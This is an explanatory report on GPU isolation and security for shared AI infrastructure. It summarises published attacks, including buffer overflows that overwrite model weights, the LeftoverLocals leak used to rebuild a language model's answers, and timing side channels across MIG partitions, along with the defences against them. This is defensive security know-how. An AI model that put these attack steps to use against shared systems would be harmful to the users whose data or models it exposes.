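MIG divides the GPU hardware into as many as seven partitions. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the feature, each partition has its own route through the memory system, including separate cache banks and memory controllers. A program that overloads its share of the cache or memory should therefore not slow programs in other partitions, and a crash in one partition should not affect the others. NVIDIA recommends MIG for clouds with many customers, though researchers have found that some information still leaks between partitions.

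An administrator can further divide a partition's compute units, for example among four programs. Those programs share the partition's memory and copy engines, so the full isolation guarantees apply only between partitions.

Partitioning a GPU with MIG can leave some of its capacity unused. MIG divides a 40 GB A100 into eight memory slices and seven compute slices, and NVIDIA allows only certain combinations. Seven partitions of the smallest size, 5 GB each, leave 5 GB unused. Two 20 GB partitions use all the memory, but each has only three compute slices, so one stays idle. A program that needs 12 GB must take a 20 GB partition, because the next size down has only 10 GB. The newer GB200 has the same problem. NVIDIA lists two partitions of 93 GB or seven of 23 GB, and the seven provide 25 GB less in total.

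Administrators can change the sizes of MIG partitions only when the affected part of the GPU is idle. That suits a provider who runs seven small services by day and one large training job at night, but not one whose demand changes from minute to minute. Li and colleagues considered MIG too rigid for Alibaba's live services.

MIG separates users on the GPU but not necessarily on the host. Users in containers still share the host's OS kernel and driver, and researchers have broken out of GPU containers into the host.

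### Virtual GPUs, whole GPUs and whole servers

Virtual machines strengthen the separation on the host because each customer has a separate OS kernel. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software (vGPU) lets several virtual machines share one GPU, which appears to each as its own device. An NVIDIA technical brief on the A100 describes two forms. In one, up to ten virtual machines take turns on the compute units. In the other, up to seven each have a MIG partition. Both forms separate addresses, and an IOMMU restricts which parts of the host's memory the GPU can reach for each virtual machine. To divide the GPU, the provider must run additional NVIDIA software on the host, and every customer on the machine depends on that software.

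Passthrough avoids this software by giving a whole GPU to one virtual machine. The customer's driver controls the GPU directly, and the IOMMU confines the GPU's memory accesses to that virtual machine's memory. GPU programs run at nearly full speed because the hypervisor doesn't handle ordinary work submissions. No other customer uses the GPU's memory, caches or compute units at the same time. In a server with eight GPUs, however, several customers may share the CPU, the main memory chips and the connections between GPUs. The provider also has to clear each GPU before giving it to the next customer.

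A customer who rents a whole server shares it with no one else, but still shares mainly the data centre's network and the provider's management systems. Many of these servers run no hypervisor, so the customer controls the operating system and can sometimes access device firmware. The provider must then make sure that one customer's changes don't survive into the next rental.

Renting out hardware in larger units leaves more of it idle. The low use at the university and at Alibaba results partly from allotting whole GPUs, and allotting whole servers wastes even more. Li and colleagues give the example of a job that occupies two GPUs in an eight-GPU server. The other six cannot serve a customer who needs a full server, however long the queue is.

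### Phones, laptops and browsers

Most phones and many laptops have an integrated GPU, which shares the main memory with the CPU. Wang and Oswald note that Intel's integrated GPUs also share some caches with the CPU. Apps normally have separate GPU address spaces, but no feature like MIG divides the hardware between them. Apps need the GPU to draw on the screen, so they can usually run GPU code without asking for permission.

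Web pages are a harder case, because users run code from strangers whenever they open one. WebGPU, a standard that lets pages run their own programs on the GPU, therefore puts the browser between the page and the device. It works in four steps:

1. The page supplies its GPU program in a special language, and the browser rejects it if it breaks the language's rules.
2. The browser translates the program for the local GPU and ensures that an out-of-range access cannot reach memory outside the page's own data.
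3. The page asks for memory and submits commands through the browser, which checks each request.
4. The browser ensures that new memory reads as zeros, so the page never sees what was there before.

With WebGPU, a web page never writes to the GPU's command queue or doorbell. WebGPU thus restores several of the checks that direct access removes, but it adds work to each command and to some memory accesses. Chrome sends the GPU work of all open sites through a single process, so separation between sites depends heavily on these checks. The checks can't determine in advance how long a GPU program will run. If one gets stuck, the system may have to reset the GPU, which can interrupt other apps.

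### TPUs and other accelerators

Google rents its TPUs in whole chips. A customer gets one or more virtual machines with chips attached, or a slice, which is a larger group of chips connected by fast dedicated links. Amazon also rents its Trainium chips whole, as part of a virtual machine. Two customers who run their own code therefore don't normally share a chip at the same time, which resembles passthrough more than MPS or MIG. Customers who only send requests to a model on these chips may share one program, as they do on GPUs.

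Most published security research concerns NVIDIA GPUs, so outsiders know less about how well other companies' accelerators protect their users. This gap matters more as operators buy from those companies, which made about 59 percent of the accelerators in the Alibaba records.

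## Which protections does code running on a GPU lack?

GPU code lacks most of the defences that make programming errors hard to exploit on a CPU. On NVIDIA's GPUs, a program can run its own data as code and overwrite its own instructions, which most CPU systems prevent. Address randomisation is weak, and stack protection is off by default. Security tools on the host can detect that a program is using the GPU but reveal very little of what it does there.

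### Errors inside a shared program

The GPU's page tables isolate programs from each other, but they don't isolate the data within a program. CUDA is based on C++, in which a program can try to read the 100th element of a 64-element array and get whatever lies beyond the array's end. For speed, CUDA doesn't check whether an access stays within bounds or whether the memory is still in use, according to *Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* (2026). Writing past the end of an array, called a buffer overflow, changes other data.

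When one person runs a program on their own data, an overflow usually causes only a crash or a wrong result. An overflow is more serious in a chatbot service, where many customers share one process. The customers can't run their own GPU code, but the size and contents of their requests affect what the GPU kernels read and write. If a kernel fails to check a length, a customer may be able to craft a request that changes other people's answers or reveals their text. The model's weights normally stay in GPU memory between requests, so one bad write to them can affect every later user until the service reloads the model.

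Such errors occur in GPU software. Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, cite a study of 175 GPU programs from benchmark collections that found 13 overflows in seven of them. They also cite a 2022 overflow in Chrome that occurred during data transfer between CPU and GPU memory and let a web page escape the browser's sandbox. They knew of no exploitable overflow in the GPU kernels of PyTorch or similar frameworks but thought it likely that some exist.

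### CPU defences and their GPU counterparts

NVIDIA's own researchers acknowledge in *cuCatch* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2023) that CUDA has fewer guardrails than CPU platforms, which had to adapt to a long series of attacks.

| Defence | On CPUs | On NVIDIA GPUs | GPUs and software tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code separate from writable data | Standard | Absent | V100, RTX 2070, RTX 3080, A100, RTX 4090; drivers 470.63 to 550.67 |
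| Randomised addresses | Standard | Weak; no effect with vGPU | The same GPUs, and Quadro T400 with driver 560.35 |
| Stack protection | Standard | Optional, with gaps | Quadro T400; CUDA 12.6 |
| Bounds checking | Absent in C and C++, standard in many other languages | Absent in CUDA | RTX A5000, A100, GH200 |
| Logging by security tools | Covers system calls | Covers setup, but not what GPU kernels do | Follows from the direct route to the GPU |

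Most CPU systems let a program write to a page of memory or execute it, but not both, so an attacker can't simply run malicious instructions sent as data. Guo and colleagues found that NVIDIA's page tables have no setting to forbid execution. The tables do have a read-only setting, but the driver didn't use it, even for code. When the researchers turned it on, the GPU blocked changes to the page. NVIDIA could therefore protect code from modification by changing its driver, but preventing the execution of data would require a new page-table format.

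Address randomisation places a program's code and data at different addresses each time it starts, so an attacker doesn't know where to find them. Guo and colleagues found that randomisation had no effect under NVIDIA's vGPU software, even when switched on. Without vGPU it worked, except that one NVIDIA library always loaded at the same address. *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert, 2025) reports that this library did move on a newer driver, but all the code moved by the same amount, so the distances between its parts stayed the same.

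Stack protection guards the return address, which is where the GPU continues when a function ends. The compiler puts a secret random value, called a canary, between the function's data and the return address. An overflow that reaches the return address normally changes the canary too, and the program stops when it detects the change. Guo and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA had not adopted canaries, but Roels and colleagues found that CUDA 12.6 offers them as an option.

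Roels and colleagues also found two weaknesses. First, the compiler leaves canaries out of functions it classifies as low-risk, and the researchers took control of a program through one of these functions. Second, a failed check stops the GPU kernel but not the CPU program, which keeps launching kernels with the same canary, so an attacker can keep guessing. The canary has seven random bytes, and an attacker who can overwrite them one at a time needs at most 7 × 256 = 1,792 attempts, compared with up to 2⁵⁶ for guessing all seven at once. The researchers recommend a new canary for every launch and expect the overhead to be negligible, though they did not measure it.

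Even if GPUs separated code from data, an attacker could still chain together short pieces of code already in memory, a technique called return-oriented programming. Guo and colleagues found 52 usable pieces in NVIDIA's library and judged them too few for arbitrary computation. Roels and colleagues found 278, plus others that work in combination, and showed that these are enough.

### What an out-of-bounds write can change

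Two studies from 2016 concluded that GPU overflows were hard to exploit. They tested a GTX Titan Black and a GTX 750 Ti, and reported that the GPU kept return addresses in a hidden place and could not run data as code. Guo and colleagues found that neither is true of GPUs from 2017 onward.

An overflow can also spread from one kind of GPU memory to another. Each thread has a private stack for its variables, stored in the same chips as global memory. All threads use the same addresses for their stacks, and the hardware directs each thread to its own data. On an RTX 3080, however, the page table also mapped a second set of addresses to the stacks, and any thread could use them. An out-of-bounds write from an array in global memory could therefore change another thread's variables or return address. The small local memory inside each compute unit was better protected because only threads in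 the same group could reach it.

Attackers can't always reach a return address, because NVIDIA's compiler usually keeps it in a register and moves it to the stack only when necessary, for example when a function calls itself or has many variables. But attackers don't always need to take control of the program. The model's weights are ordinary data in global memory, so an overflow from a nearby array could change them.

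### Attacks on neural networks

In 2021, Park and colleagues published the "Mind control attack", which Guo and colleagues describe as the first attack on neural-network frameworks through GPU memory. The attack worked on a GTX 950 and a GTX 1050 and made the networks' predictions no better than random guesses. Park and colleagues also found that programs could overwrite GPU code.

Guo and colleagues attacked newer hardware, an A100 that a virtual machine used through vGPU, with CUDA 12.4. Their target was a service that classified images sent by remote users. They planted an error in one of its GPU kernels, which copied part of the user's input into a fixed-size array without checking the length. The attack had three steps:

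1. The attacker sends an oversized input that contains instructions for the GPU.
2. The input overflows the array and replaces the return address with the location of those instructions.
3. The GPU runs the instructions, which overwrite weights in the model's first layer.

The researchers also tried return-oriented programming, which let them choose the weights to change but not their new values. The table shows the percentage of images each model classified correctly.

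| Model | Before the attack | 10% of first-layer weights changed, chosen values | All first-layer weights changed, chosen values | All first-layer weights changed, values not chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 87.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| VGG-19 | 83.6 | 13.5 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.0 | 58.2 | 44.4 | 65.3 |
| Vision Transformer | 93.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 88.5 |

Random guessing would score 10 percent for the first two models, which choose among ten categories, and 0.1 percent for the others, which choose among a thousand. Return-oriented programming did less damage because the values it wrote happened to be small and close to the original weights. It lowered the score of Flan-T5-Large, a language model, from 42 to 35 percent on a general-knowledge test. By choosing the values themselves, the researchers could reduce language models to random guessing too.

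The researchers planted the error and assumed the attacker knew where the weights were, so the experiment shows only how much damage such an error could do. A model that suddenly gets everything wrong would also attract attention. An attacker who can write any value could make smaller changes that are harder to notice, but the researchers didn't test this.

### From the GPU to the host program

The attacks described so far changed only GPU memory. A newer Linux feature, Heterogeneous Memory Management (HMM), lets GPU kernels access the memory of the CPU program that launched them, so programmers don't have to copy data back and forth. The feature is on by default in NVIDIA's open-source driver from version r535, with CUDA 12.2 or later and a recent version of Linux.

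*GHost in the Shell* (Roh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can use HMM to take over the CPU program. Address randomisation on the CPU is meant to make this difficult, but NVIDIA's library places one region of the program's memory at a fixed address, and from there a GPU kernel can work out where everything else is. The kernel can then change the data that determines what the CPU program does next. The researchers demonstrated this on PyTorch and on Chrome's GPU process. The attacker gains the program's rights, which in a model service usually include access to customers' requests and the model's files.

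The researchers also built a defence called SHELL. Their modified compiler identifies the memory that a program is meant to share with the GPU, and their modified driver denies the GPU access to the rest. The check runs only when the GPU first accesses a memory page, so the slowdown was negligible.

### Finding errors before release

NVIDIA supplies a testing tool called Compute Sanitizer, but its main memory check misses most errors. For *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench*, Singh, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 149 small CUDA programs with one deliberate error each, 108 of which accessed memory out of bounds. Without a testing tool, 104 of those 108 read or changed the wrong data. The memory check caught only 10 of the 104, and the results were identical on an RTX A5000, an A100 and a GH200.

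Compute Sanitizer's memory check mainly detects accesses to memory that nothing is using. It misses most writes that land in another array, and in a model service those writes could corrupt weights or another user's text. The tool's other checks did better on narrower problems. One caught all four programs that read memory before writing to it.

Testing also finds only the errors that the test inputs trigger. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis (2026), in *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz*, address this by generating many inputs automatically. *KernelArmor* (2026) uses AI agents to prove that existing GPU kernels are free of memory errors and unsafe interactions between threads. A proof covers every input that meets its stated assumptions and adds nothing to the running time. The CPU program must still make sure these assumptions hold, for example that an array has its stated length.

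### Checking memory accesses as the program runs

Researchers have built several systems that check memory accesses while a GPU program runs. The main ones differ in what they protect and whether they need new hardware.

| System | Method | Works on existing GPUs? | Average slowdown | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guardian | Forces addresses into the program's own region | Yes | 9% | Doesn't protect arrays within a program |
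| GPUShield | Hardware looks up each array's limits | No | 2% or less | At most 128 arrays |
| cuCatch | Compiler adds checks | Yes | Nearly 36% | Uses 12.5% more memory |
| GPUArmor | Compiler adds checks that hardware speeds up | No | 8% | Tested only in simulation |
| CuSafe | Stores limits beside each array | Yes | 13% | Built as a testing tool |

Pavlidakis and colleagues built Guardian to protect programs from each other. It makes the size of each program's memory region a power of two, so it can keep the low part of every address and replace the high part with the region's own. This slowed machine-learning programs by 4 to 12 percent. Comparing each address with the region's limits instead made programs take 1.7 times as long as normal. Guardian redirects a stray write to somewhere else in the same program's region without detecting the error, so the write can still corrupt a model.

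The other systems protect individual arrays, so they must track where each one begins and ends. GPUShield, a 2022 design, stores an array's number in the unused bits of its address, which leaves room for only 128 arrays. In *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's researchers found that 5 of their 28 test workloads exceeded that limit. Their design keeps a record for each array in memory and adds a small hardware cache for the records in current use. The cache works well because a GPU kernel tends to use only a few arrays at a time. The 2025 version of *GPUArmor* gives a slowdown of 2.3 percent, but the published version (2026) gives 8 percent. The 28 workloads in the 2025 version were mostly scientific simulations and included no neural networks, so the slowdown for machine learning could be quite different.

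*CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used only 0.3 percent more memory in tests on 44 programs, including two Llama language models. The system is probably the most practical of these for a provider today, because it protects individual arrays on ordinary GPUs. But its 13 percent slowdown is more than the 3 to 6 percent estimated earlier for checking every GPU kernel launch in the OS kernel.

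Better placement of the checks can remove most of the slowdown. On an RTX 5090, *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (2026) measured two GPU kernels central to language models. Checking every memory access slowed matrix multiplication by 17 percent and attention, the step that relates words to one another, by 22 percent. The compiler then removed checks it could prove unnecessary and moved others out of loops or to before the kernel launched. This cut the slowdown to zero for matrix multiplication and 2 percent for attention. These kernels access memory in regular patterns, which makes such proofs easier, so less regular code would probably gain less.

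Bounds checks can't catch every kind of corruption. *Gerrymandering the Warp* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes GPU kernels in which each thread checks one record and the group accepts a batch only if every thread votes to approve it. If an attacker removes the thread that found a bad record from the list of voters, the batch passes even though every memory access is within bounds.

Roels and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no academic defence against GPU memory errors had been adopted in practice. They blamed slowdowns, incomplete protection and the need for new hardware. So most GPU code probably runs without bounds checks, except in web browsers, which check GPU programs from web pages.

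### What security tools miss

Many security tools detect attacks by watching system calls, which show when a program opens a file, connects to another machine or starts another program. In the attack on the image service, the server receives a request over the network, copies the image to the GPU, runs its usual GPU kernels and sends an answer. Only the network traffic has to involve system calls, and it looks like any other customer's. The overflow and the changes to the weights happen entirely on the GPU.

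Other common checks would also miss the attack. Verifying the model's file on disk wouldn't detect it, because the file stays the same. Investigators often copy the computer's main memory after a break-in, but that copy doesn't include the GPU's separate memory. Mittal and colleagues list several studies of malware that uses the GPU, including one on the problems it causes for such investigations.

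Some signs of an attack reach the CPU. A failed canary check stops the GPU kernel, so an operator could treat repeated GPU failures as a possible attack and restart the program. Restarting also gives the program a new canary. An attacker who takes over the CPU program through heterogeneous memory management (HMM) needs system calls to open files or make new connections, which security tools can detect.

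Watching GPU kernels directly is possible, but *gpu_ext*'s monitoring tools caused a 3 to 14 percent slowdown. Periodically comparing the weights in GPU memory with the originals might slow the GPU less. Each check would read every weight once, which a language model typically does for each token, so an hourly check would take very little GPU time. It would miss changes to anything other than the weights, and an attacker who already controlled code on the GPU might be able to falsify the result.

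## Can one user read data that another left in GPU memory?

On many GPUs, including some still in use, one user can read data that another left in memory. Researchers have recovered pieces of web pages, text that a program had encrypted, and a language model's answers from data that earlier programs left in GPU memory. Most affected vendors have issued fixes, but AMD's fix for local memory works only if an administrator turns it on.

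### Why old data survives

Data stays in released memory until something overwrites it. The OS kernel therefore fills main memory with zeros before a new program can read it, but several GPU systems didn't do the same for GPU memory.

If the driver doesn't clear a piece of memory before reassigning it, page tables can't protect the old contents, because the new owner is allowed to read that memory.

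Global memory passes to another program only when the program using it frees some of it or exits. Local memory and registers are reused much more often, because each GPU kernel uses the same small stores as the one before it. Registers are even smaller than local memory and hold the numbers each thread is working on.

### Early leaks on NVIDIA and AMD cards

In *CUDA Leaks* (2013), Di Pietro and colleagues tested two NVIDIA GPUs, a Tesla C2050 for servers and a GeForce GT 640 for home computers. NVIDIA did not document whether the GPU cleared released memory, and the researchers suspected that vendors did not clear it, for the sake of speed.

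In a test of local memory, one program repeatedly wrote known numbers while another repeatedly read whatever was there. The second program recovered every number in the original order, 672 KB in total on the Tesla and 32 KB on the GeForce. This worked only while the first program was running, because CUDA cleared local memory before a program exited.

Global memory leaked data after a program exited. A new program that asked for the same amount of memory received all of the old program's data, and one that asked for a different amount received part of it. The GeForce also had a worse flaw. When a GPU kernel needs more registers than the chip has, the extra values go into global memory, and the driver sometimes put them in space that another program still owned. The researchers could read the other program's data there but not change it.

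They then ran encryption software on the GPU and searched the data left in global memory for the original text or the key. They found one or the other in 30 percent of attempts on the GeForce and 12 percent on the Tesla. However, they already knew the text and part of the key, whereas a real attacker would have to pick unknown secrets out of a large amount of other data.

GPU memory contains no record of where an image begins or how wide it is, but in 2016 Zhou and colleagues found a way to recover leftover images without one. Neighbouring rows of a picture usually look alike, so the data almost repeats at intervals of one row, and the length of the interval gives the width. The researchers used this to rebuild images left by the Chrome browser, Adobe Reader and the image editor GIMP on an AMD card, and by the mathematics program Matlab on an NVIDIA GTX 750.

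One Gmail session in Chrome left 113 recoverable images. Most were fragments, because Chrome draws a page in small tiles, but they showed the account name, the senders and the beginnings of emails. Online banking pages left account balances and a credit card number.

Virtual machines didn't prevent the leak. The researchers loaded 29 test photographs onto an AMD Radeon R7 250X from one virtual machine, shut that machine down and started another with the same GPU. From the second machine, they recovered 25 photographs completely and two partly, even though each virtual machine had the whole GPU to itself, as in many clouds today.

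### LeftoverLocals

In January 2024 Sorensen and Khlaaf disclosed that local memory leaked on GPUs from several other vendors. They called the flaw LeftoverLocals.

The test used two programs, a writer and a listener. The writer repeatedly filled local memory with a known value. The listener repeatedly copied local memory to global memory without writing anything to local memory first, and its CPU program then searched the copy for the known value. If the value appeared, the GPU had failed to separate the two programs. The listener needed fewer than ten lines of GPU code and no special privileges.

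Sorensen and Khlaaf found the leak on eight devices with GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. They found no leak on six others, with GPUs from NVIDIA, Intel, Arm and Imagination, but Google later found the flaw on other Imagination GPUs.

Larger GPUs leak more because they have more local memory. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 KB each:

84 × 64 KB = 84 × 65,536 bytes ≈ 5.5 MB

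The listener can copy this much each time it runs. The researchers tried it against a language model with 7 billion parameters and about 33 layers. If the listener runs once after each layer, one pass through the model leaks:

33 × 5.5 MB ≈ 181 MB

This matches the researchers' figure for a single query. A model runs once for each token it generates, so a long answer could expose more data.

### Rebuilding a language model's answer

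Roughly half of the leaked data, about 80 MB per pass, is model weights. That is a small part of the model, but it is enough to recognise a publicly available one. The attacker can then download the remaining weights.

The model's answer comes from its last layer. By that point, the model has reduced the text so far to a list of 4,096 numbers. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of 32,001 × 4,096 weights (about 131 million) to give a score to each of the 32,001 tokens the model can produce. A high score means the token is likely to come next.

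The table is far too large for local memory, but the attacker already has it. The list of 4,096 numbers fits easily, and fast GPU code keeps it there because every one of the 32,001 scores depends on it. The attack therefore takes four steps:

1. Watch several queries and identify the model from its leaked weights.
2. Copy the 4,096 numbers after the last layer has run.
3. Multiply them by the public weights to find the token.
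4. Repeat for each token of the answer.

The researchers recovered readable answers with a few errors. Tokens went missing or appeared twice when the GPU ran the listener at the wrong moment. Some words were replaced by related ones, such as "Facebook" in an answer that contained similar names.

The researchers made the attack easier by modifying llama.cpp, the open-source program that ran the model. They replaced its code for the last multiplication with a version that keeps the whole list in local memory. They describe this as normal practice in well-optimised code and mention a more complex method for the original program, but they demonstrated the attack on the modified one.

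Registers can leak a model's output too. Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert (2024), in *Whispering Pixels*, read leftover register values on Apple, Qualcomm and NVIDIA GPUs and used them to recover screen pixels, data from image-recognition networks and the output of language models. On NVIDIA's GPUs they could read only values that a program had recently written to memory. The attack is harder to build than LeftoverLocals because the attacker has to alter the GPU's machine code by hand. Still, NVIDIA's good result in the LeftoverLocals tests applies to local memory, not to registers.

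### Who is exposed?

The LeftoverLocals attacker has to run code on the victim's GPU while the victim is using it, which someone who can only send questions to a chatbot can't do. The attacker also needs a copy of the model to reconstruct its answers. If the model's weights are secret, the answers can't be reconstructed, but some of the weights and intermediate results would still leak.

Shared workstations and university servers fit these conditions best. Sorensen and Khlaaf saw leaks between programs on multi-user Linux servers, even when the programs ran in separate containers. The victim would probably never know, because the GPU doesn't log reads of leftover memory and the attacker's program causes almost no visible slowdown.

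Phones were harder to attack because the researchers couldn't keep a listener running in the background while another app was in use. The listener had to run side by side with the victim's app or quickly take its place. Code in web pages read only zeros, even on vulnerable devices, because the browser clears local memory for it.

Customers of large clouds were probably safer, since Amazon and Microsoft did not let different customers share a GPU. The researchers also expected products that divide a GPU among virtual machines to prevent the leak. That was probably too optimistic, because AMD later issued separate fixes for leaks between virtual machines on its MI210 and MI300X data-centre GPUs.

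### How the vendors responded

The researchers reported LeftoverLocals in September 2023 through CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, and gave vendors 125 days to prepare. In its public notice, CERT/CC said it expected a full solution to need cooperation among hardware makers, software suppliers, programmers and standards bodies.

| GPU vendor | Test result | Response |
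| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | Leaked on a phone, a tablet and a laptop | Fixed the A17 and M3 chips; the tablet stopped leaking by January 2024, but the M2 laptop did not |
| AMD | Leaked on all three GPUs | Released an optional isolation mode, starting in May 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Leaked on both phones | Released new firmware for some devices |
| Imagination | No leak on the device tested; Google found leaks on others | Released a fix in December 2023 |
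| NVIDIA | No leak | Confirmed that its devices were unaffected |
| Arm | No leak | Confirmed that its devices were unaffected |
| Intel | No leak | Did not reply |

Apple's position is the least clear. The company didn't tell the researchers which older devices it had fixed, and Sorensen still listed the M2 as vulnerable in a 2024 talk.

AMD's fix took the longest to reach users. Its bulletin on the flaw, *GPU Memory Leaks*, dates the virtual-machine fix for the MI210 to June 2025, 21 months after the researchers' report. Drivers for some older home graphics cards had a target date of October 2025.

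On Linux, the new mode is the process isolation described earlier. AMD still leaves it off by default, according to its bulletin on leftover register data, *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* (last revised in February 2026). An AMD system with default settings may therefore still leak data, even with a current driver.

A small GPU program called the "cleaner shader" clears leftover data. According to the Linux kernel documentation, an administrator can turn on isolation for the whole GPU or selected partitions, or run the shader manually, for example when a user logs out of a computer that serves one person at a time.

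Local memory must be cleared before another user's work starts. Mesa, a set of open-source graphics drivers, already cleared local memory on AMD GPUs, but used a separate GPU kernel to do it. Another user's listener could run between the victim's kernel and the clearing kernel and read the leftover data. AMD's mode prevents this by letting only one process use the GPU at a time.

Users of a GPU without a fix can clear local memory themselves by adding instructions to the end of each GPU kernel. They have to check that the compiler keeps these instructions, since it may delete writes whose values the program never reads. Few users can do this for machine learning, because most of the kernels are deep inside libraries other people wrote.

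Clearing between processes also does nothing for users who share one process, as the customers of a chatbot service do.

### Global memory leaks return

Global memory had leaked in 2013, and it still leaked on AMD GPUs in 2025. That February, AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* reported that a malicious process could read leftover data in global memory through the company's Linux drivers. Linux 6.10 and later contain a fix. AMD did not believe the flaw affected products using ROCm, its software for machine learning and other computing.

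But the driver behind ROCm had a related flaw. It cleared memory when programs released it but not when allocating it, so new buffers could contain remains of old page tables. Programs crashed when they read these remains as their own data. The advisory, which the security company Mondoo reproduces, rates the flaw as a threat to reliability, not secrecy.

Drivers can clear memory when a program releases it or when the next program asks for it. With the first method, the next program doesn't have to wait for the clearing. In *drm/amdgpu*, a change to AMD's Linux driver, Kuehling expected that clearing released memory in the background would avoid a major slowdown. The change was meant to keep hardware memory errors from spreading between processes.

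Deucher (2024) proposed clearing memory whenever a program asks the graphics driver for it. This makes the program wait, but Deucher argued that it "aligns better with user expectations". The change also removed bursts of CPU activity caused by clearing memory on release.

To save time, Linux also began tracking which pages were already clear, but this introduced an error. The bug report *drm_buddy clear page tracking sometimes returns non-zeroed pages* describes games that drew incorrectly or froze because memory that should have contained zeros did not.

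### What does clearing cost?

An NVIDIA H100 has 80 GB of global memory and can move up to 3.35 TB per second. Overwriting all of it once takes at least:

80 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second ≈ 0.024 seconds, or 24 milliseconds

Clearing the memory between customers would take only 0.0007 percent of the GPU's time, even if every customer stayed for just an hour. In the discussion of Deucher's patch, however, another developer reported that clearing with an AMD GPU's copy engine took up to 33 times as long as with its compute units. At that ratio, clearing 80 GB would take about 0.8 seconds.

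The driver only has to clear global memory when it changes owner, because page tables already protect memory that a program still owns. If a program exits and releases 16 GB, for example, clearing it takes about 5 milliseconds. If the driver instead cleared all global memory at every switch between programs, with time slices of 2 milliseconds, the GPU would spend 92 percent of its time erasing data. It would also have to reload each program's model before that program's next turn.

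Local memory and registers do need clearing at every switch, because the next program uses the same ones. This is fast because they hold very little data by comparison and all the compute units can clear theirs in parallel. If each unit writes 128 bytes per clock cycle, it clears 64 KB in 512 cycles, or about 0.2 microseconds at 2.5 GHz.

Starting the cleaning kernel takes much longer than the cleaning itself. In the A100 tests described earlier, a tiny GPU kernel took 54 microseconds to launch and finish on an idle GPU. The table uses this time as a rough upper estimate for a separate cleaning kernel, again with 2-millisecond time slices.

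| What the GPU clears | Time | Share of GPU time if repeated after every slice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 80 GB of global memory | 24 ms | 92% |
| Local memory, writing only | 0.2 µs | 0.01% |
| Local memory, with a separate kernel launch | 54 µs | 2.6% |

Di Pietro and colleagues measured a longer delay when they added clearing to the GPU kernel itself: 0.27 milliseconds on the Tesla and 1.66 milliseconds on the GeForce, regardless of how much local memory the test used. They considered this unnoticeable, which is true for one long calculation. But at the Tesla's rate, a language model that launches 320 kernels per token would spend 86 milliseconds per token on clearing, when the whole token might otherwise take 10. Those GPUs are very old and the clearing code was simple, so these times are a poor guide to current hardware. They still show why clearing after every kernel is much less attractive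 than clearing only when the GPU changes programs.

AMD's isolation mode probably slows programs most when several small ones share the GPU. AMD expects most of the slowdown to come from making processes take turns and less from clearing leftover data, but it gives no measurements. If two programs each need 40 percent of the compute units for one second, they could finish in about one second running together but would need two seconds taking turns. A program that already has the GPU to itself would run at almost the same speed.

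## Can one user infer another's work from timing?

One user can infer another's work from timing, but usually only its general features. Researchers have timed their own programs to identify the language model another user was running and estimate the length of its answers, even when the two users had separate partitions of a GPU or separate GPUs. Timing has also revealed whether someone else recently sent a particular text to a language-model service. Recovering text that the attacker can't guess in advance is much harder. Clearing memory doesn't stop these leaks, because the attacker never reads the victim's data.

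### How a delay gives information away

A side channel leaks information through timing or resource use rather than through the data itself. Suppose a program's memory reads take 800 nanoseconds when the machine is otherwise idle and 900 when another user's program is using the same memory. The first program repeatedly reads its own data and times each read. If its reads slow down for two seconds and later for eight, the other program probably did a short job and then a longer one. If the other program runs a chatbot, its second answer was probably longer.

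Caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data, give a more precise signal. An attacker fills part of a shared cache with their own data, waits, and then times a second read of that data. A slow read means another program's data has pushed the attacker's out. This technique, called prime and probe, shows which parts of the cache the other program used, and when.

Attackers usually interpret the timings by recording those of programs they already know and training a classifier to recognise the patterns. Most published accuracy figures therefore measure how well the classifier chooses among known programs. It would give an unfamiliar program the label of the known one it most resembled.

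Researchers also measure how fast two cooperating programs can send messages through a shared component, a path they call a covert channel. A working channel proves that the component leaks information, but to use it, an attacker would first need to get a program onto the victim's side.

### On a single GPU

*Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2018) was an early demonstration that one GPU user can infer another's work. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The attacker runs a program on the victim's GPU and reads the hardware performance counters, which record events such as memory accesses. From these counts the attacker could infer which website the victim opened, their typing rhythm and details of a neural network's structure.

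NVIDIA's default settings now let only administrators read these counters. That blocks the 2018 method, but the later attacks need only a clock, which any GPU program can read.

### On linked GPUs

Dutta and colleagues tested an NVIDIA DGX-1, a server with eight P100 GPUs connected by NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections. A program on one GPU can use memory on another. The researchers found that the GPU that owns the memory caches the data, not the one that requests it. An attacker can therefore reserve memory on the victim's GPU and use prime and probe on its cache from another GPU. A read over NVLink took about 630 clock cycles if the data was still in the cache and about 950 if another program had displaced it.

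In 99.91 percent of 7,200 test recordings, a classifier using this method correctly identified which of six programs the victim was running. The programs were short and quite different, such as a matrix multiplication and a histogram, and nothing else was running on the server. The researchers also distinguished four sizes of a tiny network for reading handwritten digits, because larger versions displaced more of the attacker's data, but this is far less information than an attacker would need to copy a modern model.

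The attack works only if the attacker is allowed to reserve memory on the victim's GPU. A provider can prevent it by blocking such access between customers. Later researchers instead measured congestion on NVLink to infer how GPUs were communicating. This requires the attacker to saturate the link, which becomes harder as links get faster.

### Across MIG partitions

MIG gives each partition its own data caches and route to memory, but Zhang and colleagues found in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023) that partitions still share the last-level translation lookaside buffer (TLB). This cache stores recent address translations so that the GPU doesn't have to consult the page tables every time. The researchers used it as a covert channel between partitions. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024), which has co-authors at NVIDIA, found that ordinary programs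 in different partitions also slow each other down through the shared TLB.

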